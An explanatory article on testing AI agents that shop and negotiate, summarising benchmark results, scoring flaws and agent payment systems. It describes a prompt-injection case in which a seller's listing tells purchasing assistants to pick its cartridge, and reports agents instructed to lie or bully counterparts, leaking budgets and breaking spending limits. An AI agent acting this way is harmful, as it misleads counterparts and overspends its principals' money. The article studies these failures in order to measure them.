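# Testing AI agents that buy, sell and bargain in marketplaces

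## What a marketplace test of an AI agent measures

An AI agent that buys and sells is a language model with tools and instructions that let it search a catalogue, send messages, make an offer and pay. Companies now offer agents that shop for people, and researchers have built mock shops, haggling games and artificial markets to test how well such agents perform. An agent's principal is the person or business it acts for. The counterpart is the other party to the deal, either a human shopkeeper or another agent. A marketplace test gives the agent a task, such as buying a desk for no more than $100, and compares what the principal gets with what the principal could have got.

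A purchase has many steps, though, and a poor result can begin at any of them.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a student asks an agent to find her a used desk for $100 or less. She hasn't mentioned that it must fit an alcove or that she has no car. The agent has to learn this, and if it never asks, it will search for the wrong desks. Agents also misread complete instructions. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, told seller agents what their goods had cost to produce. In 20% of its games, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, treated that cost as its target price and tried to sell at no profit.

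The agent then searches the listings. It sees only what the search engine returns for its query, so it can miss the best desk if it words the query badly or habitually stops at the first page. Next, it has to ask questions, because listings leave things out. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market with agents on both sides, the buyer's agent starts without knowing who can fill the order or at what price, and the seller's agent does not know the buyer's budget. Questions narrow these gaps in knowledge but carry risks. The student's agent may forget to ask whether the desk can be taken apart, believe a false answer, or reveal that the student would pay up to $100, which leaves the seller little reason to accept less.

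While bargaining, an agent can open too high, concede too fast, or hold out until the seller leaves. It can also agree to $110, which is a constraint violation because the deal breaks one of the principal's limits. If several sellers reply, the agent has to choose among them, and two biases can affect its choice. Position bias is a tendency to pick an item because of where it appears in a list or on a page. First-proposal bias is a tendency to take the first offer that arrives without comparing it with later ones.

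A deal can still fail at payment or delivery. An agent can pay the wrong amount, or pay for something its principal never approved. A shop's fraud software can mistake an honest agent for a malicious bot and refuse the card. Even a successful payment may not get the buyer the item. When OpenAI launched its payment tool for agents in November 2026, it warned that approving a payment does not necessarily place an order, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*. Delivery also shows whether a selling agent keeps its promises.

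According to Bansal and colleagues, most research before Magentic Marketplace studied one step in isolation, usually negotiation. Testing negotiation alone makes a bad price easy to trace, because it must come from the negotiation. But such a test cannot reveal that an agent has bargained well for the wrong item, such as a desk that does not fit the buyer's space.

### Reservation prices and surplus

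Scoring a deal requires knowing the buyer's reservation price, which is the most she will pay, and the seller's, which is the least he will accept. Real buyers and sellers rarely reveal these. Suppose the student would pay $100 for the desk and its owner would take $70. The $30 difference is the surplus, and the sale price divides it. At $80 the buyer gains $20 and the seller gains $10. At $95 the buyer gains $5 and the seller gains $25. Any price from $70 to $100 leaves the total gain at $30, so haggling changes only how the two sides split it, but if they fail to agree, both gain nothing. Tests with many participants can measure consumer welfare, which is the value received minus the price paid, added up over all the buyers in the market.

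If the owner would instead take no less than $110, no price suits both sides, and the right result is no sale. A test that counts completed deals would give a lower score to an agent that correctly walked away than to one that overspent.

Because real reservation prices are secret, experimenters assign them. They might privately tell the buyer's agent that a desk is worth $100 to its principal, and tell the seller's agent that $70 is the lowest acceptable price. They can then calculate exactly how much each side gained from a sale. Assigning the values makes the test somewhat less realistic, since people are often unsure what a desk is worth to them until they see it.

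### Where the tests came from

Tests of shopping and tests of bargaining developed separately. In *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a mock online shop from 1.18 million Amazon products and collected 12,087 written requests for an agent to fulfil. Their best model bought something that met the whole request 29% of the time. Human experts succeeded 59% of the time, and a crude rule of pasting the request into the search box and buying the first result succeeded 9.6% of the time. Two years later, Bianchi and colleagues tested bargaining without the shop. In one game on their platform, NegotiationArena, a seller agent whose item had cost 40 units faced a buyer agent willing to pay 60. Neither knew the other's figure, and they had ten rounds to agree. GPT-4 was the best buyer, paying an average of 41. The models in both studies are long out of date, so their scores don't show what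 agents can do now.

The scoring rules are still instructive. WebShop gives a purchase this reward:

reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The type-match factor lowers the score when the agent buys an obviously different kind of product, such as butter instead of plant-based meat, even if both are cruelty-free and come in packs of two. One request was for black-and-blue sneakers with soft soles, good in the rain, for less than $90. That request has two attributes, one option and one price limit, for a total of four points. Buying the right shoe at $95 earns three quarters of the reward, while buying it at either $89 or $45 earns the full reward. WebShop therefore measures whether an agent bought something acceptable, but not whether it overpaid within the limit.

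NegotiationArena, by contrast, measures how the buyer and seller split the surplus. At a price of 41, for example, the buyer gets 19 of the 20 units. But the sellers were language models too, and for most pairings of models the price ended below the midpoint of 50, so buying was the easier role in that game. A bargaining score always depends on the agent's counterparts and role as well as the agent itself, and a ranking that leaves those out is easy to overinterpret.

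### Trading badly and being misled

Neither of these scores separates low competence from susceptibility to manipulation. Competence is how close an agent comes to the best available result when nobody tries to mislead it. Susceptibility to manipulation is how much worse its result becomes when somebody adds misleading content and everything else stays the same.

Suppose two offices each use an agent to order one printer cartridge a month. The first agent ignores delivery charges and overpays by $6 every time. The second compares offers perfectly for nine months. In the tenth, a seller writes in a listing that purchasing assistants must select this cartridge because no other fits the customer's printer. The agent obeys this prompt injection (text in material an agent reads that poses as an instruction to it) and overpays by $60. Over the ten months each office has lost $60, an average of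 $6 an order, so both agents would get the same score on a test that reports only the average loss.

The two agents are not equal, and they need different fixes. Better arithmetic would fix the agent that ignores delivery charges but not the one that obeys instructions planted in listings. The risks also differ. The loss from ignoring delivery charges stays at $6 from month to month. Once sellers discover that the planted sentence works, they can all use it, and the obedient agent's loss may rise to $60 on every order. The average also depends on how many doctored listings the tester includes. With none, the obedient agent shows no loss, and with one in every search, its loss is ten times the other agent's. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting two figures separately: the loss in an honest market (the baseline loss) and the further loss when manipulation is added (the manipulation loss).

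One agent can manipulate another through ordinary conversation, without hidden instructions. Bianchi and colleagues told one copy of GPT-4 to fake desperation and beg, then had it negotiate with a standard copy. These tactics, which a human negotiator would recognise, raised the first copy's payoff by 20%.

### The agent as the deceiver

The same experiment shows a third possibility, that an agent harms its counterpart. The begging agent was lying, and by the usual measure it had become a better negotiator. An agent that calls a veneered desk solid oak, or promises it to one buyer and sells it to another, may have no baseline loss or manipulation loss, because the harm falls on the counterpart. A test that records only the principal's gains will rank such an agent near the top.

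To catch deception, testers have to compare what an agent said with what it knew, and what it promised with what it later did. An agent that repeats a seller's false description may only be mistaken. It also matters whether the agent was told to deceive. In NegotiationArena the researchers told agents to deceive, so the 20% figure indicates how much an agent could gain by lying when bargaining against GPT-4, but does not show how often an agent would lie unprompted.

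Bad conduct doesn't always earn an agent more money, either. Bianchi and colleagues also told GPT-4 to be sly and insulting in a game where two players must agree on how to split $100 or both get nothing. The sly version won 82% of the games that had a winner. But win rate alone would overstate its success, because more of its talks collapsed and its average payoff, around $49, was about the same as the ordinary version's.

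Newer benchmarks have started to report agents' conduct as well as their results. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapted negotiation exercises from business-school courses and profiled each model on how well it followed instructions, how accurately it calculated, and how a judge rated its deception and reputation. The models differed on these measures, which is a good reason to distrust any leaderboard that reports only deal values.

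### What people can use at the end of 2026

The available services have changed several times in little more than a year. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let ChatGPT users in the United States buy from Etsy sellers inside the chat. It used the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard that OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe. OpenAI said at the time that users would confirm every step and that each payment token would work only for specific amounts and merchants.

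In March 2026 OpenAI admitted, in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), that the first version of Instant Checkout lacked flexibility, and it let merchants go back to their own checkouts. OpenAI had been connecting some merchants by hand, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is turning into a shopping platform*. Retailers such as Target, Sephora and Best Buy now use the protocol behind it to supply product data, which ChatGPT shows as side-by-side comparisons. OpenAI's documentation still listed Instant Checkout as an option for approved partners, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery*.

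OpenAI returned to payments on November 13, 2026, when it announced ChatGPT Wallet in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The tool works through dots, OpenAI's personal agent service. The user stores a card once. Before each purchase she sees the items, the total and the card, and approves with a fingerprint, Face ID or a similar check. The card network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop handles the real one. For now, only adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States with eligible American cards can use it. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, OpenAI expects that users will later approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, category and time. A more immediate problem is that many shops have set up defences to stop automated checkout and must now tell welcome bots from unwelcome ones. This problem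 will probably fall mostly on merchants, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026).

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are cryptographically signed digital contracts, as proof of what the user authorised. IBM's *AI gets a wallet* gives two examples. A shopper who asks for white shoes creates an intent mandate. When she approves a pair the agent has found, she signs a cart mandate that fixes the exact item and price. A fan who wants concert tickets the moment they go on sale signs an intent mandate in advance, with a price limit and other conditions. The agent generates the cart mandate by itself once it finds tickets that meet those conditions.

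Google has since given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body known for passkeys, and released version 0.2, which supports purchases with no human present, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reported that a FIDO working group with chairs from Mastercard and Visa took over AP2's development in April 2026. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) argues that merchants should not wait for one standard to win, because probably none will.

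Demand for full delegation is uncertain. The law professor Bartholomew (2026) writes in *What we lose when AI does our shopping* that most consumers in a Bain & Company survey would not want an agent to complete a purchase on its own. He adds that sellers are deploying agents too, including some that Salesforce advertises as able to "effortlessly upsell". A shopper's agent may well have to deal with a seller's agent designed to get the shopper to spend more.

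Signatures and approval screens offer limited protection against that. In a dispute, AP2's records can show what information each party had, but according to the headline of Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), they don't help when an agent buys something its user never approved. A purchase can also satisfy every condition and still be a poor one. If the student's mandate allows $100 and her agent pays $99 for a desk while an equally good one is on sale for $75, the purchase still complies with the mandate. She would catch a $140 desk on the approval screen, but the screen wouldn't show her the cheaper desk that the search never returned, or the false sentence in the listing that led her agent to stop looking.

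## Bargaining over a retail price: two agents and a budget

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a common kind of haggling, in which one agent sells a product with a listed price and another tries to buy it for less. The experiment, known as A2A-NT after its published code, first appeared in June 2025, followed by a one-page entry in a workshop's proceedings that November. They tested nine models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3, the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and two sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates below describe agents from mid-2025 and earlier, but the failures and the weaknesses of the scores meant to catch them are still worth knowing.

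### How one negotiation runs

The researchers collected 100 real products and their retail prices from electronics, motor vehicles and real estate, and sampled 50 for the main experiment. Sellers rarely publish what their stock costs them, so the researchers asked GPT-4o to estimate each wholesale cost. Their sample entry is a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596, exactly 80% of the price, which looks like a rule of thumb. This does no harm in the game, because the seller has to cover the estimated cost whether or not it is accurate. But such an estimate would mislead anyone who used the results to predict a real dealer's losses.

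Both agents see the retail price and the product's features. Only the seller sees the wholesale cost, and only the buyer sees its budget. The buyer writes first, and the two then take turns. After each exchange, GPT-4o judges whether the buyer has accepted the deal, rejected it or continued bargaining. A separate prompt extracts the price from the seller's message, and that becomes the sale price if the buyer has accepted. Thirty rounds without a decision count as a rejection.

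The judge can also add errors. Suppose the seller asks $900 and the buyer replies, "At $850 we'd have a deal." If the judge takes this for acceptance, the experiment records a sale at $900, which counts as the buyer breaking an $850 budget. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often the judge was right. The price extractor also ignores extras, so a buyer who wins a free warranty instead of a discount appears to have won nothing. Some newer tests do without the judge. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of price negotiation, the agent must return its decision in a fixed format that software can read.

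Each of the nine models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Each seller-buyer pairing negotiated once over each of the 50 products at each of the five budgets, for a total of 20,250 negotiations.

### Five budgets for the same product

The researchers set each buyer's budget by formula. For a product with a retail price of $1,000 and a wholesale cost of $700, the five budgets are as follows.

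| Budget level | Budget | Prices within both limits | Discount a valid deal can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (1.2 × retail) | $1,200 | $700 to $1,200 | −20% to 30% |
| Retail | $1,000 | $700 to $1,000 | 0% to 30% |
| Mid (halfway between retail and wholesale) | $850 | $700 to $850 | 15% to 30% |
| Wholesale | $700 | $700 only | 30% |
| Low (0.8 × wholesale) | $560 | none | none |

The low budget is a deliberate trap. At $560 no sale can satisfy both principals, so the right result is a refusal.

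The main score is the price reduction rate:

price reduction rate = (retail price − final price) ÷ retail price

Selling the $1,000 product for $900 is a 10% reduction. A higher rate is better for the buyer and worse for the seller. But the formula leaves out the buyer's budget and the seller's cost. A buyer that pays $900 on an $850 budget still scores 10%, even though it has spent more than its principal allowed. The rate also doesn't show how much of the seller's margin the buyer won. A 10% discount takes a third of the $300 margin on the $1,000 product, but half the margin on the Camry.

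### How much the choice of model mattered

Judged by price reduction rate, o3 was the best negotiator as both buyer and seller, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were close behind, and GPT-3.5 was last. Sellers ranked differently by total profit, with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 earning 13.3 and 12 times as much as GPT-3.5. As a seller, o3 kept its prices high but closed fewer deals than average at every budget. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit margin per sale but also made relatively few sales, while GPT-3.5 and the Qwen models sold often at low prices.

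The seller's model affected the price far more than the buyer's did. Changing the seller moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, compared with 2.6 points for changing the buyer when GPT-3.5 was the seller. Zhu and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but part of the difference may be because the seller knows its cost and can judge how far it can afford to lower the price, whereas the buyer has to guess.

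The pattern may not hold in other markets. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 newer models run an online business for a simulated year and buy stock from suppliers that each behaved in one of six ways. The buying model made a large difference, and the supplier's type mattered much less. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 0.811 of the bargaining range on average and Kimi K2.6 kept 0.596, on a scale where accepting the supplier's first quote scores 0.50.

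To measure how much a weak agent costs its owner, Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models as the weak ones. They compared 39 negotiations that all seven pairings completed. When two copies of DeepSeek-R1 faced each other, the average payment was $1,423,090. Weak buyers paid between 1.1% and about 2.1% more than that. Weak sellers facing a strong buyer received about 9.5% less on average, and GPT-3.5 received 14.13% less.

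That last figure is a fall in the price received, although *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes it as lost profit. The fall in profit would be much larger. In the GPT-3.5 case, the average discount rose from 6.11% to 17.35%. On the $1,000 product, those discounts would lower the price from about $939 to $827 and the seller's profit over the $700 cost from $239 to $127, a 47% drop in profit.

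The average payment of $1.4 million also shows that real estate dominates the dollar comparison. The 39 baseline deals add up to about $55 million. If one of them were a $1,000 phone and the seller accepted half price, the average payment would fall by only $13. Total profit, the basis of the 13.3-fold figure, has the same weakness. Averaging the percentage discounts instead weights every product equally. The stronger agent still gets better prices, but the size of its advantage changes. As a buyer, GPT-3.5 then pays about 3.3% more than DeepSeek-R1 rather than 2.1%, and as a seller it receives about 12% less rather than 14%.

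Larger models generally did better. Zhu and colleagues ran a separate tournament among six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones won bigger discounts as buyers and conceded less as sellers. In the main experiment, bargaining skill correlated very strongly with scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam (0.93), and less strongly with parameter count (0.53). *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports a similar advantage across more than 30 models and 5,000 games. More capable agents reached more efficient deals and took more of the surplus when bargaining with weaker ones. Giving a model more computing time to think did not reliably help it bargain. Project Deal later tested for gaps between models by having agents trade their owners' real belongings.

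### Over budget and below cost

An over-budget purchase and a below-cost sale are both constraint violations. Zhu and colleagues divided the number of each by all the negotiations a model attempted, which gave these rates:

| Model | Over budget as buyer | Below cost as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
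| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

These averages understate the risk of overspending for a buyer with a small budget. Models went over budget only at the three budget levels below the retail price. If each of the five levels supplied a fifth of the negotiations, Qwen2.5-7B overspent in nearly 20% of the negotiations at those three levels, and GPT-4.1 in 3.6%. Sellers also did worst at the low budget, where Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost almost 18.5% of the time. o4-mini occasionally sold below cost at that level too, but never at any other.

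Agents that bargain well can still exceed their budgets. Zhu and colleagues did find that an index combining all four of their failure measures fell as bargaining skill rose, with a correlation of −0.67. But that correlation is based on only six models, and six unrelated pairs of numbers would be correlated that strongly about one time in seven. Also, o3 negotiated the largest discounts but went over budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini.

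Stanford HAI gives an example of a budget violation. A buyer had $500 to spend on an iPhone that normally costs $1,000. The agent negotiated the price down to $900 and bought the phone, going $400 over budget. Measured by price reduction rate, the purchase still counts as a respectable 10% discount.

A spending cap enforced outside the model would have stopped that purchase. The agent could still have agreed to $900, but the payment software or a signed spending mandate would have blocked the payment. A seller can likewise set a price floor in its checkout system. These controls work no matter how badly the model follows instructions, so there is little reason to rely on the prompt alone. But a $1,200 cap would still let an agent pay $1,100 for a product that retails for $1,000.

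### Paying more than the listed price

Some agents paid more than the retail price. Zhu and colleagues define the overpayment rate as the share of completed deals in which this happened. The rate rose mainly at the high budget, the only level at which a buyer could pay more than retail and stay within its budget. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models overpaid to some degree. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not.

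The researchers read a sample of the conversations to find out why. Often the seller asked early on how much the buyer could spend, and the buyer answered. The seller then moved its offer towards that figure, even above its own listed price, and the buyer accepted without objecting.

Zhu and colleagues report that the buyers revealed their budgets despite an instruction not to do so unless necessary. That instruction appears in their summary of the buyer's prompt but not in the full prompt in their appendix. The full prompt forbids revealing "internal thoughts or strategy", which a model might not take to include the budget. It also tells the buyer to say it cannot afford an offer that is too high, which gives the seller a clue about the limit. If the appendix is accurate, some of these buyers made a bargaining mistake rather than disobeying an instruction.

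Other tests explicitly tell the agent to keep its price limit secret. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), one task asks an agent to sell a 2019 Honda Civic for $15,000. The owner would accept $12,000 but forbids the agent to reveal that figure, or even that a minimum exists. The buyer opens by asking for the lowest price the agent would take, then presses for several turns. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that sellers, too, often disclosed their minimum early, against instructions, when they ran on the small models GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano.

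The conversations in A2A-NT are good evidence that disclosure causes overpayment, but not proof, because the buyers that reveal their budgets may be the same weak models that would accept an inflated price anyway. To separate these explanations, a tester has to control who knows what and keep everything else the same. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) does this with information cards in the agents' prompts. One agent can receive a card with both reservation prices while its counterpart receives the card with the least information. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) also varies what each agent knows, with 320 trials for each model. It compares four conditions: both agents know the other's reservation price, only the buyer does, only the seller does, or neither does.

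For the $1,000 product and a $1,200 budget, three versions of the test would be enough. In the first, the seller never learns the budget. In the second, the researchers tell the seller privately, and comparing the result with the first version shows the effect of the seller's knowledge. In the third, the buyer announces the budget in its opening message, and comparing the result with the second version shows the effect of the announcement.

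There is some reason to expect the number an agent states to matter more than what it knows about its counterpart. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about their counterpart's preferences in negotiations over several issues. The agents understood the information, but it did not reliably get them better deals. Opening offers had much more influence on the final agreement. This result may not carry over to haggling over a single price.

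A buyer can also reveal its budget through its opening offer, because a buyer with a larger budget may start higher. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) prevents this by drawing every buyer's first offer from between 25% and 30% of the list price, regardless of budget. A2A-NT has no such rule, so its sellers could have learned something about the budget from the opening offer.

### Stopping too early or too late

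A buyer agent can overpay even when it stays under the retail price. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with budgets at or above retail tended to accept the first price within budget, despite instructions to get the lowest possible price. They call this early settlement. The average discount fell as the budget rose, and the highest and lowest averages differed by nearly nine percentage points. The researchers warn that users who give their agents generous limits may regularly overpay.

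Part of that gap comes from the budget limit rather than from how hard the agent bargains. A buyer with $850 can't spend more than that on the $1,000 product, so each of its valid purchases shows a discount of at least 15%, while a buyer with $1,000 can pay full price. So two agents that bargain equally hard will show different average discounts if their budgets differ. Comparing the $1,000 and $1,200 budgets is fairer, since both allow any price up to retail. If an agent pays $920 with the smaller budget and $980 with the larger one, and the seller behaves identically in both cases, the agent loses $60 by having more money available.

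The opposite failure is deadlock, which Zhu and colleagues define as reaching 30 rounds with neither a deal nor a clear rejection. It was most common among weaker buyers with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. Typically the seller named its final price and the buyer kept asking for less. When the budget is $560 and the cost is $700, such a buyer is right not to purchase, but the 30 rounds add unnecessary computing costs.

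Newer models seem more likely to stop early. In *PrefBench* (2026), where agents sell to simulated buyers with hidden preferences, most agreements came right after the seller's first decision. Agents may also be failing to end negotiations in a different way. In E-Commerce Bench, they opened 10.9% of their supplier negotiations partway through the year and never returned to them.

### Why a high deal rate can be a bad sign

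The deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in a sale, does not directly measure negotiating ability, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Any sale at the low budget, one of the five they tested, breaks the buyer's or the seller's limit, so two agents that always obeyed their limits could close at most 80% of their negotiations. At the wholesale budget, the only valid price gives neither side any gain, and agents that skipped those sales too would close at most 60%. A pair that always made a deal would harm one of its principals in at least a fifth of its negotiations. GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B, which sold below cost most often, had above-average deal rates at all five budgets.

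Another problem with the deal rate is that it barely varies among newer models. All 18 models in E-Commerce Bench reached a deal in at least 96% of the negotiations they concluded with honest suppliers. The small differences that remain can be misleading. In PrefBench, changing the prompt for DeepSeek V4 Flash raised its deal rate from 99.03% to 99.93% but cut its average profit by 39%, from $6,749 to $4,143.

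TERMS-Bench uses a better score, the buyer's share of the surplus, which is negative if the buyer pays more than its reservation price and zero if there is no deal. A buyer with a reservation price of $850 gains $50 by paying $800, loses $50 by paying $900, and gets nothing for walking away. Refusing a bad deal therefore scores higher than accepting it, which neither the deal rate nor the price reduction rate can guarantee.

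This score needs one correction when applied to A2A-NT, because a buyer's budget isn't always its reservation price. A buyer with a $1,200 budget would not knowingly pay $1,100 for something another shop sells at $1,000. If the tester uses the budget as the reservation price, that purchase scores a gain of $100. Using the lower of the budget and the retail price instead gives a loss of $100.

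## Bargaining compared with economic theory, and a tournament of instructed agents

The price reduction rate can show that o3 negotiated lower prices than GPT-3.5, but not how well a perfectly rational buyer would have done in the same position. Game theory can be used to calculate that when a game is simple enough to solve. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran a solvable game from supply chain research with nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The models ranged from GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, which newer models have since surpassed.

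### A contract with one secret

In the game, a manufacturer makes a product for $30 a unit and a shop sells it to the public for $60. They bargain over a contract that sets how many units the shop orders and how much it pays for the whole order. The shop knows whether demand will be high (80 units on average) or low (40 units). The manufacturer knows only that the two are equally likely. Both sides know everything else. The agents take turns making offers, accompanied by written messages, for up to ten rounds. If they don't agree, both earn nothing.

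The order size determines the surplus available to the two sides, and the payment affects only how they divide it. Demand varies around its average, and unsold units are worth nothing, so ordering another unit pays off only if the chance of selling it is at least one half. The best order is therefore the average demand, which is 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. When demand is high, an order of 80 sells about 76 units on average and brings in $4,561. Subtracting $2,400 in production costs leaves a surplus of $2,161. When demand is low, the largest possible surplus is $961. Liang and Xu measure efficiency as a share of the largest possible surplus in each case.

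Waiting also costs money in this game. Each agent has a discount factor, the fraction of a profit's value that remains after one round of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a profit of $100 is worth $90 if the deal comes a round later, and $81 if it comes two rounds later. Liang and Xu told each agent both factors. They tried four combinations. In one, both agents were patient (0.9), and in the other three, one agent was less patient (the buyer at 0.7 or 0.4, or the seller at 0.4).

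### How theory solves the game

The solution builds on a 1982 model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which nobody has a secret. Suppose the surplus is $1,000, both factors are 0.9, and the buyer makes the first offer. If the seller refuses, it gets to propose in the next round. Suppose it could then keep $526. That is worth only $474 to it now, because of the delay, so the buyer can offer $474 and keep $526, and the seller has no reason to refuse. The same reasoning applies when the seller goes first, and $526 is the only figure for which both calculations agree. In general:

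first proposer's share = (1 − other side's factor) ÷ (1 − product of both factors)

Under this formula, a less patient player gets a smaller share of the surplus. If a seller with a discount factor of 0.9 makes the opening offer, a buyer with a discount factor of 0.4 gets about 6% of the surplus.

The shop's secret complicates this, because a shop with high demand would like to pass for one with low demand. A manufacturer that expects poor sales will settle for less money. The solution to such a game is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side has a complete plan, updates its beliefs about the other side based on the offers it sees, and cannot gain by changing its plan while the other side keeps its own. Liang and Xu used a published solution for games in which the seller makes the first offer and derived their own for games in which the buyer does.

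When the seller opens, it makes an offer that a high-demand buyer will accept. A low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts in round two. When the buyer opens, its offer reveals its demand, and the deal closes in round one. Across these cases, rational players would need 1.25 rounds on average and would always agree.

### What the extra rounds cost

In the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself 240 times, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. The agents agreed in 98.9% of them and captured 95.4% of the available surplus before discounting. Most of the remaining surplus was lost through badly chosen order sizes in otherwise sound deals, and about a quarter through the few negotiations that failed. But the agents took 2.98 rounds on average, more than twice as many as the theory requires.

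In the earlier example with two patient sides, a surplus of $1,000 in round one is worth $900 in round two and $810 in round three. Rational players would close three quarters of their deals in round one and the rest in round two, for an average of $975. A pair of agents that always closed in round three would get $165 less. The loss is much greater if one side is impatient. If the buyer's discount factor is 0.4 and the two agree on an equal split in round three, the buyer's $500 is worth $80 and the seller's $500 is worth $405, so more than half the surplus is lost. Liang and Xu report that delay in their experiment lost 21% to 34% of the maximum surplus, depending on the discount factors.

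The stronger models' advantage disappeared when the surplus was discounted for delay. Before discounting, the three flagship models captured 98.9% of the surplus and the three weakest captured 91.0%. After discounting, both groups captured about 65%, because the flagships bargained for longer. Qwen3-Max's share fell the most, from 98.7% to 50.8%.

Whether a company should worry about this depends on how long a round takes. Two extra rounds add only seconds when agents can exchange offers directly, but they could add days if a manager has to approve every counteroffer. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test, which seems right. The agents did at least respond to discounting, since removing it from the prompts of two patient agents lengthened the average negotiation from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds.

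Part of the delay came from the sellers' opening offers. On average, sellers proposed an order of 60.5 units, about halfway between the best sizes for high-demand and low-demand shops and wrong for both. Under the theory, a seller should aim its offer at one kind of shop. Buyers did better when they opened, asking for about 78 units when demand was high and 42 when it was low.

The weaker models also signed contracts that lost money, although they were instructed to refuse any such deal. This happened in 19.2% of negotiations for the weakest group, 0.6% for the middle group and never for the flagships. GPT-4o-mini did it 36.2% of the time. The models usually overestimated the shop's income. A shop that orders 80 units and assumes it will sell them all expects $4,800, so a payment of $4,700 looks profitable. But its expected income is only $4,561, which means an expected loss of $139. Liang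 and Xu recommend that companies using weaker models automatically check every contract's profit before signing.

### Who got the surplus

Buyers received 53.5% of the surplus on average. Patience increased an agent's share, but by less than theory predicts. When the buyer was very impatient and the seller patient, the buyer got 40.2%, compared with a predicted 13%. When the buyer was patient and the seller very impatient, the buyer got 70.9%, compared with a predicted 91%. All nine models produced splits closer to even than theory predicts.

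An agent can do well for its principal when a deal departs from theory. If an impatient buyer gets 40% instead of the theoretical 13%, the buyer has bargained well and the seller has conceded too much. The equilibrium plan is only guaranteed to be best against a counterpart that also follows it. When Liang and Xu paired the three flagship models with one another, Gemini 3 Pro was the buyer that ended up furthest from the theoretical split, and it also took the largest share. A theoretical benchmark is therefore more reliable for measuring waste, such as a bad order size or a late deal, than for judging which side bargained well.

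*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), a study on Google DeepMind's site, compared 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same bargaining games. The statistical agents earned the most even though the other players often rejected their aggressive proposals, which shows that a high rejection rate, like a low deal rate, can accompany good results.

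The split also differed by company. When models played copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Qwen3-Max buyers got 91%, but self-play can't show whether the model buys very well or sells very badly. Games against other companies' models pointed mostly to bad selling. As a seller, Qwen3-Max kept 34% of the surplus against GPT-5.2 and 21% against Gemini 3 Pro. As a buyer against Gemini 3 Pro, it got 61%, a respectable share but far below 91%.

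Liang and Xu also argue that a principal can usefully set the discount factor in the prompt to make an agent act more or less patient than the principal really is. They report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in how agents split the surplus. But the factors in that analysis, which did not include the model's maker, explained only about 15% of the total variation. Liang and Xu also told each agent how patient the other side was, and the agents had no reason to doubt it. A real supplier might not believe a buyer's agent that claims to be in no hurry.

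### A tournament of written instructions

People who deploy an agent can write much more than a discount factor into its prompt. To see which instructions work, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran an international competition in which 278 people wrote prompts for bargaining agents. The competition took place in February 2025, according to Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. The paper has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The 2025 version reports 180,098 negotiations and the 2026 version reports 182,812.

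Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences between agents came from their instructions rather than from the model. The organisers began each prompt by telling the model to "Pretend that you have never learned anything about negotiation", then had it follow the participant's advice. Participants practised on the sale of a used lamp. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. The final had 197 agents and three tasks: the price of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. Every agent met every other agent twice in each task, once in each role, so each agent negotiated 392 times per task.

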